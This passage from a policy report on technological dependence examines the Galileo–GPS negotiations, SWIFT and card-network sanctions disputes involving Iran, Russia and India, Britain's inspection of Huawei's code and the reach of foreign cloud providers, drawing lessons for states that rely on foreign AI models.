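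Europe had also wanted a wider civilian signal, BOC(1.5, 1.5), which was expected to be more accurate. A few months before the signing, Times Higher Education (2004) reported that the Americans objected because jamming this signal would disturb the M-code. Europe accepted the narrower signal. It also agreed to consult Washington before requiring anyone to use Galileo, which limited one way of raising money from the system. The security criteria that Galileo's signals must meet are classified, and only member states with a military secrecy agreement with the United States may see them in full.

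The United States dropped its opposition and agreed to add the common civilian signal to future GPS satellites, so that one receiver could easily use both GPS and Galileo. Like Europe, it agreed to give notice of signal changes, which the other side can delay by raising security or interference concerns within three months. It also accepted that European governments would have an encrypted service it did not control.

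Washington got most of what it had asked for on the military question. Wastnage, a journalist at FlightGlobal, had reported that Commission sources expected both sides to shift frequencies slightly, but the M-code stayed where the Pentagon had put it. Europe won acceptance of Galileo, which the Americans had called unnecessary, but gained no say over GPS. Under the agreement, either side can restrict access to its open signal for reasons of national security and can withdraw with a year's notice. The agreement provides only consultation for resolving disputes. It did not formally enter into force until 12 December 2011, according to the *Agreement on the Promotion, Provision and Use of Galileo and GPS* (Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, 2012).

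Europe got these terms eighteen months before its first test satellite flew. Its funded programme and claim to frequencies were enough because they threatened something the Pentagon cared about. A state can therefore gain leverage from an alternative it is still building, if the other side believes the state will finish it.

### What the substitutes cost

The Commission estimated in 1999 that Galileo would cost €2.2 to €2.9 billion, and by late 2001 press reports put the cost at €3.4 to €4 billion. In January 2004 the Commission still planned to start service in 2008, according to Times Higher Education's *The Commission welcomes the latest US statements on Galileo* (2004). Private investors were to pay part of the cost, but negotiations with them collapsed in 2007 and the EU took over the funding. It budgeted €3.4 billion for 2007 to 2013 and about €7 billion for 2014 to 2020, which also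 covered running costs and a smaller system that corrects GPS signals over Europe. The first services began in December 2016, almost eighteen years after the proposal and eight years late.

Those budgets come to about €1.50 per person per year across some 500 million residents. The figures support what Loyola de Palacio, the EU's transport commissioner, said in 2001, that the obstacle was "not one of cost, but of a political decision". China took even longer, launching the last satellite of BeiDou's global system in June 2020, 26 years after starting the programme.

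These delays did little harm because GPS kept working in the meantime, and a position accurate to a few metres was as useful in 2016 as in 2000. An AI model that arrives eight years late is worth very little, so Galileo is a poor precedent for governments now paying for their own models. The finished system does protect users, because their phones would fall back on Galileo if GPS failed. When a fault took Galileo down for about a week in July 2019, phones fell back on GPS, and most users noticed nothing.

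### Britain outside Galileo

Britain had put about £1.2 billion into Galileo, and a British firm had built the first test satellite. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the Commission said in 2018 that British companies could no longer work on the Public Regulated Service (PRS), Galileo's encrypted signal for governments. EU rules from 2011, which Britain had helped to make, let non-members use the PRS only under a special agreement. The Commission was willing to discuss British use of the service but not a British role in building it. Washington had given the Commission much the same answer about GPS in 1998. The British government refused to let its forces rely on a system whose security it could not check from inside.

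In August 2018 the British government set aside £92 million to study a British satellite navigation system, and that winter the prime minister, Theresa May, said Britain would build one. Cost estimates ranged from £3 billion to £5 billion. In September 2020 the government cancelled the project and began looking for cheaper options. Britain could do without both Galileo and its own system because, as an American ally, it still had the encrypted GPS signal.

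## SWIFT and card networks, 2006 to 2026

GPS users pay no fees and sign no contracts, so their governments have nothing to withhold. Payment networks rely on contracts, fees and licences, which give a host state more to bargain with. Any government whose currency or banks the provider cannot do without can also put pressure on it, even if the provider is headquartered elsewhere.

### What the two kinds of network do

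SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries messages between banks but does not hold deposits or move money. When a company in Milan pays a supplier in Mumbai, the Milan bank debits its customer and sends a SWIFT message naming the two parties, the amount and the date. The Mumbai bank credits the supplier and takes the same sum out of an account that the Milan bank keeps with it. If the two banks hold no accounts with each other, they go through a third bank that has accounts with both. For dollar payments, that bank is normally in the United States. A bank that loses SWIFT can still send instructions by telex or email, but few partner banks will act on them because they cannot easily verify the sender.

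Banks founded SWIFT in 1973 as a cooperative under Belgian law, with its headquarters outside Brussels. More than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries use it. The member banks own it and elect its board. The National Bank of Belgium leads a group of central banks that oversees it. Belgium, and with it the EU, is therefore SWIFT's home state, and the United States is a host state.

A card network connects a shop's bank to its customers' banks. When someone taps a card, the shop's bank sends a request to the network, which routes it to the bank that issued the card. That bank checks the account and answers within a second or two. Later the network adds up what each bank owes the others, and the banks settle the differences. Visa and Mastercard, the two largest international networks, are publicly traded American companies. European banks used to own Visa's European business, but sold it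 to the American company in 2016 for about €18 billion.

### The subpoenas and the vote of February 2010

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began sending SWIFT subpoenas for records at its operating centre in Virginia. SWIFT then kept a copy of every message at both of its centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia, so a US subpoena also gave the Treasury details of payments between two European banks. Treasury analysts searched the data for transactions by suspected terrorists under the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP). SWIFT complied but negotiated some limits, including the right for its own staff to watch the searches and stop them. The central banks that oversaw SWIFT knew of the programme and treated it as outside their remit. The *New York Times* and other American newspapers revealed it to the public in June 2006.

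That autumn Belgium's privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken Belgian data protection law, and the EU's national privacy regulators agreed, but the searches continued. The practical change came from SWIFT's own decision in 2007 to open a third centre in Switzerland. From January 2010 it stored messages sent within Europe only in Europe. A subpoena served in Virginia no longer reached them, so the Treasury needed European consent to obtain them.

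EU governments signed a nine-month interim agreement on 30 November 2009, one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over such agreements. The Parliament used its new power on 11 February 2010 and rejected the agreement by 378 votes to 196, although Hillary Clinton, the US Secretary of State, had telephoned its president to argue for it. The two sides negotiated again. The Parliament approved a new text on 8 July by 484 votes to 109, and it took effect on 1 August. The main changes were these:

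- Europol, the EU's police agency, must confirm that each American request is justified and narrowly drawn before SWIFT hands anything over.
- An overseer appointed by the European Commission reviews searches in Washington alongside other independent monitors, and may block them.
- People can ask through their national data protection authority whether the Treasury has respected their rights, and can have false data corrected.
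- The EU was to study a system of its own that would extract the relevant data in Europe, so that less would leave for the United States.

The bulk transfers, to which many members had objected most, continued because SWIFT could not pick out one suspect's messages before sending them. In 2011 the body that supervised Europol's data protection found that Europol had approved written American requests that were too general for it to judge. The Commission dropped the idea of a European extraction system in 2013. That October, after reports that the US National Security Agency had tapped SWIFT directly, the Parliament voted 280 to 254 to ask for the agreement's suspension, but the Commission declined.

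The Parliament won its concessions because it controlled something the Treasury wanted and could no longer get by subpoena. Its objections to the programme had little effect for more than three years, while the copies were kept in Virginia.

### Iran, 2012 and 2018

In early 2012 a US Senate committee approved a bill that threatened SWIFT with sanctions if it kept serving Iranian banks that the US had blacklisted. The EU was also tightening its own sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme. SWIFT announced in February that it was ready to act, but it waited for a European legal order. On 15 March the EU prohibited SWIFT from serving Iranian banks on the European list, and SWIFT disconnected them two days later.

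The Iranian banks returned to SWIFT in early 2016, after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a 2015 agreement with the United States, European governments, Russia and China. President Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement on 8 May 2018. The EU stayed in and wanted its companies to keep trading with Iran.

Its legal instrument was the blocking statute, a regulation from 1996 written against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. In August 2018 the EU added the revived Iran sanctions to the statute's list. For the foreign laws on that list, it does four things:

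- It forbids EU companies to comply, unless the Commission authorises them because defiance would seriously damage their interests.
- It tells companies to inform the Commission when the foreign laws affect them.
- It bars European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws.
- It lets a company that suffers losses sue whoever caused them.

On 2 November 2018 the US Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, warned that SWIFT could itself face sanctions. American law by then allowed the president to penalise messaging providers and their directors, who came from the large international banks. On 5 November, the day the American sanctions returned in full, SWIFT announced that it was suspending some Iranian banks. It called the step regrettable and said it was protecting the stability of the global financial system, without mentioning American law. That wording made it harder to bring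 a case under the EU's blocking statute, which forbids companies to obey the American laws it lists but lets them drop a customer for other reasons. The EU's Court of Justice later limited this defence. In a 2021 case between Iran's Bank Melli and Deutsche Telekom, it held that a company may end a contract without giving reasons, but must prove that it was not obeying American sanctions if the evidence suggests that it was.

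Companies had little reason in 2018 to fear the EU statute that barred them from complying with US sanctions on Iran. Each member state set its own penalties, and in Germany the maximum fine was €500,000. The French oil company Total left an Iranian gas project worth billions of dollars that summer. Even the EU's lender, the European Investment Bank, declined to finance business in Iran, because it raises money on American markets and its president feared losing access to them.

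### Why INSTEX carried almost no trade

France, Germany and Britain registered INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges, in Paris in January 2019. They designed it to let trade with Iran continue without cross-border payments, so that no bank would need SWIFT or dollars.

Suppose a German firm sells medicine worth €500,000 to a hospital in Tehran, and an Italian firm buys pistachios for the same sum from an Iranian exporter. INSTEX arranges for the Italian firm to pay the German firm in euros, within Europe. Its Iranian counterpart arranges for the hospital to pay the pistachio exporter in rials. Both sales are then settled without any money moving between Iran and Europe.

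INSTEX could settle only as much trade as the smaller of two flows, EU imports from Iran and EU exports to Iran. The EU imported about €9 billion of goods from Iran in 2018, mostly oil, but only about €0.7 billion in 2019, when it exported around €4.5 billion. Even if every importer and exporter had used INSTEX, it could have matched only about a sixth of those exports. Oil imports would have closed the gap, but INSTEX did not handle oil. Its founders limited it at first to food, medicine and medical devices, which American sanctions already exempted.

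Large companies stayed away because they feared losing their American business, and a new payment channel did not reduce that risk. Iran was slow to set up its side and resented a scheme that left out oil. INSTEX completed its only transaction, a sale of medical goods worth about €500,000, in March 2020. Its shareholders, by then ten European countries, decided in 2023 to close it and blamed Iran for obstructing it. Iran's conduct contributed to the failure, but the imbalance in trade and the companies' fear of Washington would have kept the volume small in any case.

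### Russia: from the first card cut-offs to the exit of 2022

On 20 March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the US Treasury sanctioned Bank Rossiya, a lender close to the Russian leadership. The next day, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving cards from Bank Rossiya and a few connected banks. Cards from one of these, SMP Bank, worked again within days, after the networks concluded that the sanctions on its owners did not cover the bank. The episode affected a small part of the market, but the two firms handled around nine-tenths of Russian card payments and used systems abroad to process even purchases made in Moscow shops.

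President Vladimir Putin signed a law on 5 May that required foreign card networks to process domestic payments inside Russia and barred them from cutting off Russian banks on their own initiative. It also required them to deposit with the central bank a sum equal to two days of their turnover in the country, from which the state could take fines for any interruption. Analysts at Morgan Stanley put the combined deposit for Visa and Mastercard at about $2.9 billion, several times what the two firms earned in Russia in a year.

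The deposit would have made it more expensive for a network to follow an American sanctions order, because the network would have risked its own money as well as losing one bank's fees. Visa and Mastercard objected, and that autumn the government softened the law by waiving the deposit for any network that passed its domestic processing to a new national operator. Both firms accepted, so Russia gave up the deposit but still got control of domestic processing.

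Russia's central bank set up the new operator, the National Payment Card System (NSPK), in July 2014 and wholly owns it. During 2015 NSPK took over processing domestic Visa and Mastercard payments. That December the first banks issued NSPK's own card, Mir. Few people had a reason to want one, so a 2017 law required the state to pay public employees, and eventually pensioners, through Mir. By the end of 2021 Mir had about a quarter of domestic card payments.

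On 5 March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Visa and Mastercard announced that they were suspending their Russian business, which brought in roughly 4% of each company's revenue. A Russian-issued Visa card still worked in a Moscow shop because the payment didn't use Visa's computers. The shop's bank sent the request to NSPK, NSPK passed it to the bank that had issued the card, and the central bank settled the difference between the two banks. Banks told customers to ignore the expiry dates. The same card failed in Paris or on a foreign website because those requests had to pass through Visa's international system, and foreign-issued cards failed in Russia for the same reason.

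Mir did not replace Visa and Mastercard abroad. Several Turkish banks accepted Mir cards until September 2022, when the US Treasury warned that foreign banks risked sanctions if they made new agreements with NSPK, which runs Mir. Turkey's main banks stopped accepting the cards within weeks. The Treasury sanctioned NSPK itself in February 2024.

Russia's 2014 law greatly reduced the harm to Russia when the card networks left in 2022, though it did not stop them from leaving. Their departure mainly hurt travellers and online shoppers, whereas in 2014 it would have halted everyday shopping.

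### India's storage rule and three bans

On 6 April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, gave payment companies six months to start storing their Indian data only in India. FinTech Futures' *Reserve Bank of India lifts onboarding restrictions on American Express* reports that the rule covers full transaction details, payment instructions, and information collected or processed along the way. The central bank said it needed unrestricted access to the data to supervise the companies. It later clarified that they could process a payment abroad if they deleted the foreign copy and returned the data to India within a day.

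The companies resisted, warning of higher infrastructure costs, damage to their global fraud detection and effects on planned investments in India, according to The Business Standard's *India c.bank lifts curbs on AmEx after compliance on data rules*. The fraud concern had some merit, since a network spots stolen cards partly by comparing purchases in different countries. Two US senators wrote to India's prime minister in October 2018 to ask for a softer rule. The central bank kept the rule, and after two and a half years it began to punish firms that had not complied.

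| Firm | No new Indian customers from | Ban lifted | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners Club | 1 May 2021 | November 2021 | 6 months |
| Mastercard | 22 July 2021 | 16 June 2022 | 11 months |
| American Express | 1 May 2021 | 24 August 2022 | 16 months |

The Reserve Bank of India (2021) wrote in its order against Mastercard that the firm had not complied despite "considerable time and adequate opportunities". Existing customers' cards kept working, but Mastercard could not sign up new customers and lost future growth in one of the world's fastest-growing payment markets while its rivals kept adding customers. RBL Bank, which had issued its credit cards only on Mastercard's network, announced an agreement with Visa the day after the order.

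Each ban ended when the central bank accepted that the firm had complied. The Reserve Bank of India (2022) cited "satisfactory compliance" in Mastercard's case, and used the same words in *RBI lifts the business restrictions imposed on Diners Club International Ltd*. American Express attributed its release to significant local investment in technology and staff. Its active cards fell by only about 9%, from 1.5 million when the ban was announced to 1.36 million in June 2022, according to BQ Prime's *RBI Lifts Business Restrictions Placed On American Express*. American Express may have had less reason to hurry than Mastercard because its Indian business was smaller.

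The bans got the firms to move the data, as India had asked. Neither the firms' critics nor their defenders have measured any resulting improvement in the safety of card payments. Visa had complied without being banned.

### Why India and Russia succeeded where the EU failed

The EU could not keep SWIFT connected to Iran, even though SWIFT was a European company under European law. Russia and India, however, changed how the American companies Visa and Mastercard worked. Based on headquarters alone, one would have expected the opposite results.

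Each firm acted according to what it stood to lose. Iranian banks accounted for about two million of SWIFT's some four billion messages in 2010, or 0.05% of the traffic, so dropping them lost SWIFT almost no business. Defying Washington could have brought sanctions on SWIFT and its directors, and the loss of American banks and much of the world's dollar business. Under the blocking statute, SWIFT risked only a small and uncertain fine. No plausible European penalty would have changed its decision unless it threatened SWIFT's existence, and carrying out that threat would have stopped Europe's own payments.

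India's and Russia's demands did not conflict with any US order. American officials complained about India's rule, but no US law forbade Mastercard to keep its Indian data in Mumbai. Complying took a few buildings of computers and some engineering, and it gave the companies access to a large market. But in December 2014, months after accepting Russia's demand for domestic processing, Visa and Mastercard both stopped serving Crimea to comply with new US sanctions.

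The governments also had different alternatives. India had other networks, including RuPay, a domestic card scheme launched by Indian banks in 2012, and a fast-growing system for paying by phone directly from bank accounts, so it could freeze one foreign firm with little harm to itself. Russia in 2014 had no switch of its own, and expelling Visa and Mastercard would have caused chaos. This weakened its threat and may be why it dropped the deposit. The EU had no replacement for SWIFT.

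SWIFT disconnected banks when European law required it to in March 2012 and again in March 2022, when the EU removed seven Russian banks. The US government also wanted both disconnections. European and American law conflicted only over the 2018 disconnection, and there European law had no effect on what SWIFT did. SWIFT had also complied with US Treasury subpoenas, and Belgium's privacy commission judged that doing so broke Belgian law. Two cases are limited evidence, but Total and the European Investment Bank also put their American interests first in 2018.

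For AI, this suggests that a host state is more likely to win demands about local arrangements, such as where a provider stores customer data, than a demand that the provider refuse an order from its own government. Russia's defence is harder to copy. NSPK could take over because routing card payments requires no secret known only to Visa. An AI model left running on local computers would keep working after its provider withdrew, but it would soon fall behind newer models. Few developers would leave their weights where a hostile government could take them.

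### Europe's cards and the digital euro in 2026

Europe is in roughly the position Russia was in before 2014. The European Central Bank (ECB) found that international schemes, chiefly Visa and Mastercard, carried 61% of card payments in the euro area in 2022, and that 13 of the 20 countries then using the euro had no national card scheme. Cards from national schemes, such as those in France and Germany, usually need an American brand on them to work in other countries.

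The ECB's answer is the digital euro, central bank money that people could spend online and in shops. Banks and fintech companies would offer the wallets, and the central bank would guarantee the money and run the underlying system. The project began as a response to the decline of cash, but Reuters reported in *Digital euro clears key hurdle* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) that it had become more pressing since Trump returned to office and Europeans began to fear that the United States might use Visa and Mastercard against them. The digital euro would do roughly what NSPK did for rouble payments. If the American networks withdrew, Europeans could still pay one another, but to pay in Tokyo, for example, they would still need a card that works there.

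The European Parliament's economic committee approved the draft law on the digital euro on 23 June 2026, after three years of argument in which banks worried about losing deposits and fees. Three right-wing groups challenged the decision. According to the European Parliament's *Digital euro* (2026), the full chamber voted 416 to 169, with 22 abstentions, on 9 July to open talks with EU governments.

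Those talks have stalled over the same problem as in 2018. In June, Sky TG24's *Euro digitale, dalle norme anti-Usa ai servizi base gratis* (2026) reported that the committee's text included rules against US sanctions. Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l’UE rinvia l’accordo sulle regole* (2026), citing the Italian news agency ANSA, reported that negotiators broke up on 19 November after more than 14 hours. They had not agreed on whether people under foreign sanctions that the EU does not recognise must have access to digital euro services. The negotiators' examples included judges of the International Criminal Court whom the United States has sanctioned. They had also not agreed on how to divide the costs among banks, payment firms and shops.

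A right of access would be hard to enforce. The ECB would run the central system, and Washington is unlikely to sanction a central bank of that size. But the customer would deal with a commercial bank, and most large European banks need dollars. Such a bank would face the same choice as SWIFT, because European law would require it to serve the judge and American law could penalize it for doing so. The law could reduce this conflict by letting people open a wallet directly with a public body, or with a small bank with no American business.

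*Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says* (Euronews, 2026) reports that on 11 November an ECB official was still pointing to a pledge by Brussels to agree on the digital euro law by the end of the year. The ECB has kept preparing in the meantime. *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes a trial in the second half of 2027, in which staff at the ECB and 19 national central banks will pay with a test version through 36 payment companies. The first digital euros could follow in 2029 if the law, which was still a draft in early December, passes by the end of 2026.

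## Inspecting a foreign supplier: BlackBerry and Huawei, 2010 to 2020

India's storage rule gave its central bank access to payment data but little knowledge of how the card networks' systems worked. A government that is worried about the product itself needs people who can examine how it works. Britain inspected equipment from the Chinese company Huawei for more than ten years, which is the closest precedent for a state testing a foreign developer's AI model. In 2010, when those inspections began, three other governments made the simpler demand that BlackBerry let them read its customers' messages.

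### BlackBerry, 2010

The Canadian company Research In Motion (RIM) made BlackBerry phones. Its corporate service encrypted email between each phone and a server the customer ran, using keys the customer created. RIM relayed the traffic but could not read it. Its consumer chat service, BlackBerry Messenger, was less secure because every phone used the same built-in key and RIM could decrypt the messages.

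On 1 August 2010 the telecoms regulator of the United Arab Emirates announced that it would suspend BlackBerry messaging, email and web browsing from 11 October. Saudi Arabia ordered its phone companies to block BlackBerry Messenger the same week, and India gave RIM, BlackBerry's maker, until the end of August to open its services to the security agencies. The three countries had roughly two million BlackBerry users.

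Saudi Arabia relented within days, amid press reports that RIM would put a server in the kingdom. The Emirates dropped their ban three days before it was due to start. They said the service now met their rules but published no terms. India extended its deadline several times. RIM gave Indian agencies access to Messenger chats and later installed a server in Mumbai, but it maintained that it had no keys to corporate email, and India eventually settled without them.

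RIM made the concessions it could, but the design of its corporate service prevented it from making the others. No government had examined how the phones worked. The concessions did not make them safer, and the one on Messenger made them less private.

### Why Britain set up an inspection centre

BT, the former state telephone company, told British officials in 2003 that Huawei wanted to supply part of a £10 billion rebuild of its network. BT signed a contract in 2005, but officials did not tell ministers until 2006, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by the parliamentarians who oversee Britain's intelligence agencies. BT began installing the equipment in January 2007. A 1984 law would have let the government intervene, but officials thought the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences would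 be too serious. The government would also have had to compensate BT.

Britain therefore began to manage the risk after Huawei was already in the network, when expelling it would have been expensive. Britain's main leverage was that Huawei wanted its approval to help win contracts elsewhere. In November 2010, under an arrangement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire.

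Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, who numbered 38 by the end of 2018. They examined source code and tested the hardware in copies of British operators' networks. All of them needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, sponsored the clearances and could block an appointment by refusing one.

The parliamentary committee objected in 2013 that the inspectors worked for Huawei, the company they were inspecting, and recommended making them GCHQ employees. Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, disagreed in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He argued that Huawei's non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers would complicate access for outsiders, and that taxpayers might become liable if GCHQ stood between Huawei and its customers. He proposed that GCHQ lead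 the choice of senior staff and that a new Oversight Board check the centre's independence.

The Board began work in early 2014. GCHQ's head of cyber security chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government, Huawei, the centre, BT and Vodafone. It met about four times a year, received a GCHQ review of the centre's technical competence, and published an annual report. It also commissioned yearly audits from Ernst & Young, which repeatedly found no major concerns about interference from Huawei's headquarters. Huawei's code turned out to be a bigger problem than the ownership that had alarmed Parliament.

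### Was the inspected code the code in the network?

Telecom equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions compiled from source code. Reading the source code shows what the equipment does only if the binary was built from that code. To check, inspectors compile the source themselves and compare the result with the binary the supplier ships. The two need not be identical, but inspectors must be able to explain any difference, a standard the centre called "binary equivalence". AI testing, including UK AISI's, faces the same problem, since a developer can submit one version of a model for testing and serve another to users.

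HCSEC first tried the comparison in 2011 but could not do it because Huawei's headquarters was sending only part of the source code. Two years later, Darroch's review nevertheless called Huawei's cooperation "exemplary". Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017.

With the full code, the centre found that Huawei could not reliably rebuild its own products. The build computers were cluttered with files from earlier jobs, and outdated tools could produce different binaries from the same source. British officials had demanded better control of code and tools since 2010. By 2018 engineers had achieved a repeatable build for one of four pilot products, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their systems.

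### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

The HCSEC Oversight Board's early verdicts were favourable. In *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* (2016), it said that the centre had provided assurance that risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". It reported fewer basic errors than five years earlier, although code quality was still below good industry practice. The Board reached the same overall conclusion in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017).

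It changed its verdict in the *Annual Report 2018*, saying that it could give "only limited assurance", and its later verdicts were no better. The build problem was one reason. Another was that Huawei's products depended on third-party software, including an operating system, that would lose regular support in 2020, although Huawei planned to keep many of the products in service longer. Officials had discovered this on a visit to Shenzhen.

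| Report (work of previous year) | Products evaluated | Builds matched to source | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 39 | 1 | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2020 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2021 | 24 | 8 during the year | No overall improvement in quality |

The *Annual Report 2019* gave the most detail. Inspectors had compared older and newer versions of the software for a 4G base station, hoping to see Huawei's improvements take effect. The older version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from four releases. Duplicates are dangerous because a programmer may fix a flaw in one copy and leave it in the others. The newer version had only six complete copies, but it still contained code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

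The inspectors also examined how the software copied data in memory. An unsafe copying function does not check whether the data will fit, so an attacker who sends too much can overwrite neighbouring memory and perhaps take control. Huawei's own rules forbade such functions. On a circuit board that handled traffic from outside, about 600 of some 5,600 direct calls to memory-copying functions were to unsafe ones. Elsewhere in the code, programmers had defined functions with "safe" in their names that just called the unsafe ones. The Board wrote that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice".

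Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that now led the work, attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. Huawei (2019) responded that the report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors (hidden ways in). The evidence did not establish this, because the inspectors could not yet show that the code they had read was the code in the network. Accidental flaws can also be as useful to a spy as deliberate ones.

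### Huawei's $2 billion promise

In September 2018 the Board asked Huawei for a plan to repair just one product, the 4G base station. The October plan mostly described Huawei's existing procedures, and Huawei had not produced a better one after four more weeks. It then accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on changing how it wrote software. In its 2019 report the Board called the $2 billion a "proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities" and noted that Huawei's strong promises since 2012 had brought no visible improvement.

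The *Annual Report 2020* shows that British pressure led Huawei to fix most of the individual faults from earlier reports. After inspectors found critical flaws in fixed-line broadband equipment, the NCSC required Huawei to patch them, rewrite the faulty code and redesign the product's security. Huawei issued the patch on time, but added a command with it that switched off some of the product's other defences, and did not finish the rewrite. The NCSC saw "no sign of genuine transformation" and suspected that Huawei was repairing products for Britain without changing its practice worldwide.

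By the end of 2020, according to the *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 52% of the circuit boards that used the ageing operating system, and another 23% had reached the end of their supported life. Huawei had also fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported that year, but the inspectors still found no overall improvement in the quality of its software.

The result resembles India's dealings with Mastercard, in that the host state got specific changes on its own territory. This time the host state also wanted the provider to change how it worked in its home country, but it did not get that.

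### Seeing, judging and compelling

Seeing how a product works, judging whether it is good enough and making the supplier change it are separate powers, and Britain had them to very different degrees.

British inspectors could see a great deal of Huawei's work. Officials visited its sites in China, and on one visit had engineers run searches on the live development system while they watched. But access depended on Huawei's cooperation, and for years the company supplied incomplete code and the inspectors could not make it supply the rest. They also could not see products that Huawei had yet to build, and they could not assume that one inspection covered much else. In 2019, for example, four British operators were using five different versions of the same 5G base station.

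The Board published its judgments in reports that its members adopted unanimously, so Huawei's own executives endorsed the criticism. Publication probably gave Britain more influence than any legal power, since it threatened the reputation Huawei hoped to build there. In The Strategist's *Huawei* (2018), an Australian commentator warned that the 2018 findings would not reassure anyone worried about Huawei's place in Australia's 5G network. Australia barred the company from that network a month later, mainly citing the risk that a foreign government might direct suppliers.

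Neither the centre nor the Board could compel anyone, and the Board had no say over Huawei's worldwide repair programme or what British operators bought. One operator installed a Huawei text-messaging system despite problems the centre had found. It expected to move to a later version that the centre could evaluate, but had not done so by the time of the 2018 report. In extreme cases the NCSC could direct repairs to equipment already in Britain, as it did with the broadband flaws, but the Board did not consider this sustainable.

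### The decision to remove Huawei from 5G

In January 2020, after the "limited assurance" verdict had been published, the UK government let Huawei stay in 5G networks but barred it from their sensitive core and capped its share of the rest at 35%. It also made the evaluation centre's continued work a condition.

On 14 July the government reversed its position, banning operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and requiring them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The Board had published no new findings in between and said it had no input into the decisions.

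American policy had changed. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the firms named on it. In May 2020 it extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using American technology. Practically every advanced chip factory used such technology, so Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts. The NCSC concluded that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance for some of those products.

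The centre's findings still mattered, because a company with a disorderly build process is poorly placed to redesign its products in a hurry. Politics also mattered, since Washington had been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei and 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled over the issue in March. The NCSC's technical advice may therefore also have given ministers a convenient reason to remove the company. But the findings alone had led to a cap, and ministers ordered removal only after the chip rule.

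The United States controlled something Huawei needed, although it was neither Huawei's home state nor an important customer. Few states have this kind of upstream leverage, and the United States used it without regard to British inspection. The sanctions also hampered the British inspection centre, which had trouble obtaining testing tools because it was part of Huawei's British company and therefore on the Entity List. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the list.

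Britain lacked compulsory powers, so in November 2021 it passed a law that let ministers order operators to limit or remove equipment from named suppliers. The law binds the operators, which are in Britain, but does not compel Huawei to improve its software.

### The case for inspection

The officials who ran the system saw the bad reports as evidence that it worked, and the NCSC argued in 2019 that finding the defects showed the model "working properly". "Limited assurance" referred to confidence in managing the risk over the long term, and the Board said that British networks were no more vulnerable than they had been the year before. Operators received details of several hundred flaws and issues in 2018 alone and could plan around them. As far as the NCSC knew, the flaws it described in its 2020 report had not been exploited in Britain.

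This defence is strong for equipment already in use but much weaker for new products, which the Board itself expected to be difficult to manage until Huawei changed its engineering. Britain had no equivalent centre for Ericsson and Nokia, so the long list of defects does not show how much worse Huawei was than its rivals.

Inspection was also cheap. It took about forty people, Huawei paid for it, and it let Britain use the equipment for a decade. When the government ordered the equipment removed, it estimated that its 2020 restrictions would together cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

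## Cloud and office software, 2013 to 2026

Britain could give its phone companies until 2027 to remove Huawei's 5G equipment because a base station keeps working after a government stops trusting its maker. Office software used to be similar. A ministry bought a copy, installed it on its own computers and could run it for years, even if the seller refused to supply updates. Now it usually rents the software over the internet, and the firm that runs the service can end it within hours.

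### How a rented service stops

In a suite such as Microsoft 365, emails and documents normally sit on Microsoft's servers, and users sign in through a directory that Microsoft hosts. To cut someone off, an administrator disables the account. The user can then no longer sign in, and any open sessions end when their access tokens expire, typically in about an hour. Word installed on a laptop keeps working longer, but it must contact Microsoft at least every 30 days to confirm the subscription. Without that confirmation, it still opens documents but doesn't let anyone edit them.

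Both Microsoft and the customer's administrators can disable an account, so outsiders can't easily tell who did it. Customers have even less control over a closed AI model, because the weights never leave the provider's computers. A model with published weights is more like purchased software, because the customer can keep a copy.

Storing data at home does not end a state's dependence on a foreign provider, because whoever administers the servers still controls them. If an American company administers a server in Frankfurt, that company is still subject to American law.

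### Snowden and the CLOUD Act

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had copied. The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained foreigners' communications from nine American internet companies, including Microsoft and Google. That August the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, predicted that American cloud firms would lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. But the firms kept growing, and the research firm Synergy estimates that European providers' share of their own cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022.

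Distrust led the firms to change some of their practices. After a report in October 2013 that the NSA was copying traffic between data centres abroad, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft encrypted those links, which protected customers everywhere. From 2016 Microsoft also offered a cloud for Germany in which a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom controlled access to customers' data. It cost more than the ordinary service and had fewer features. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for it in 2018 and closed it in 2021.

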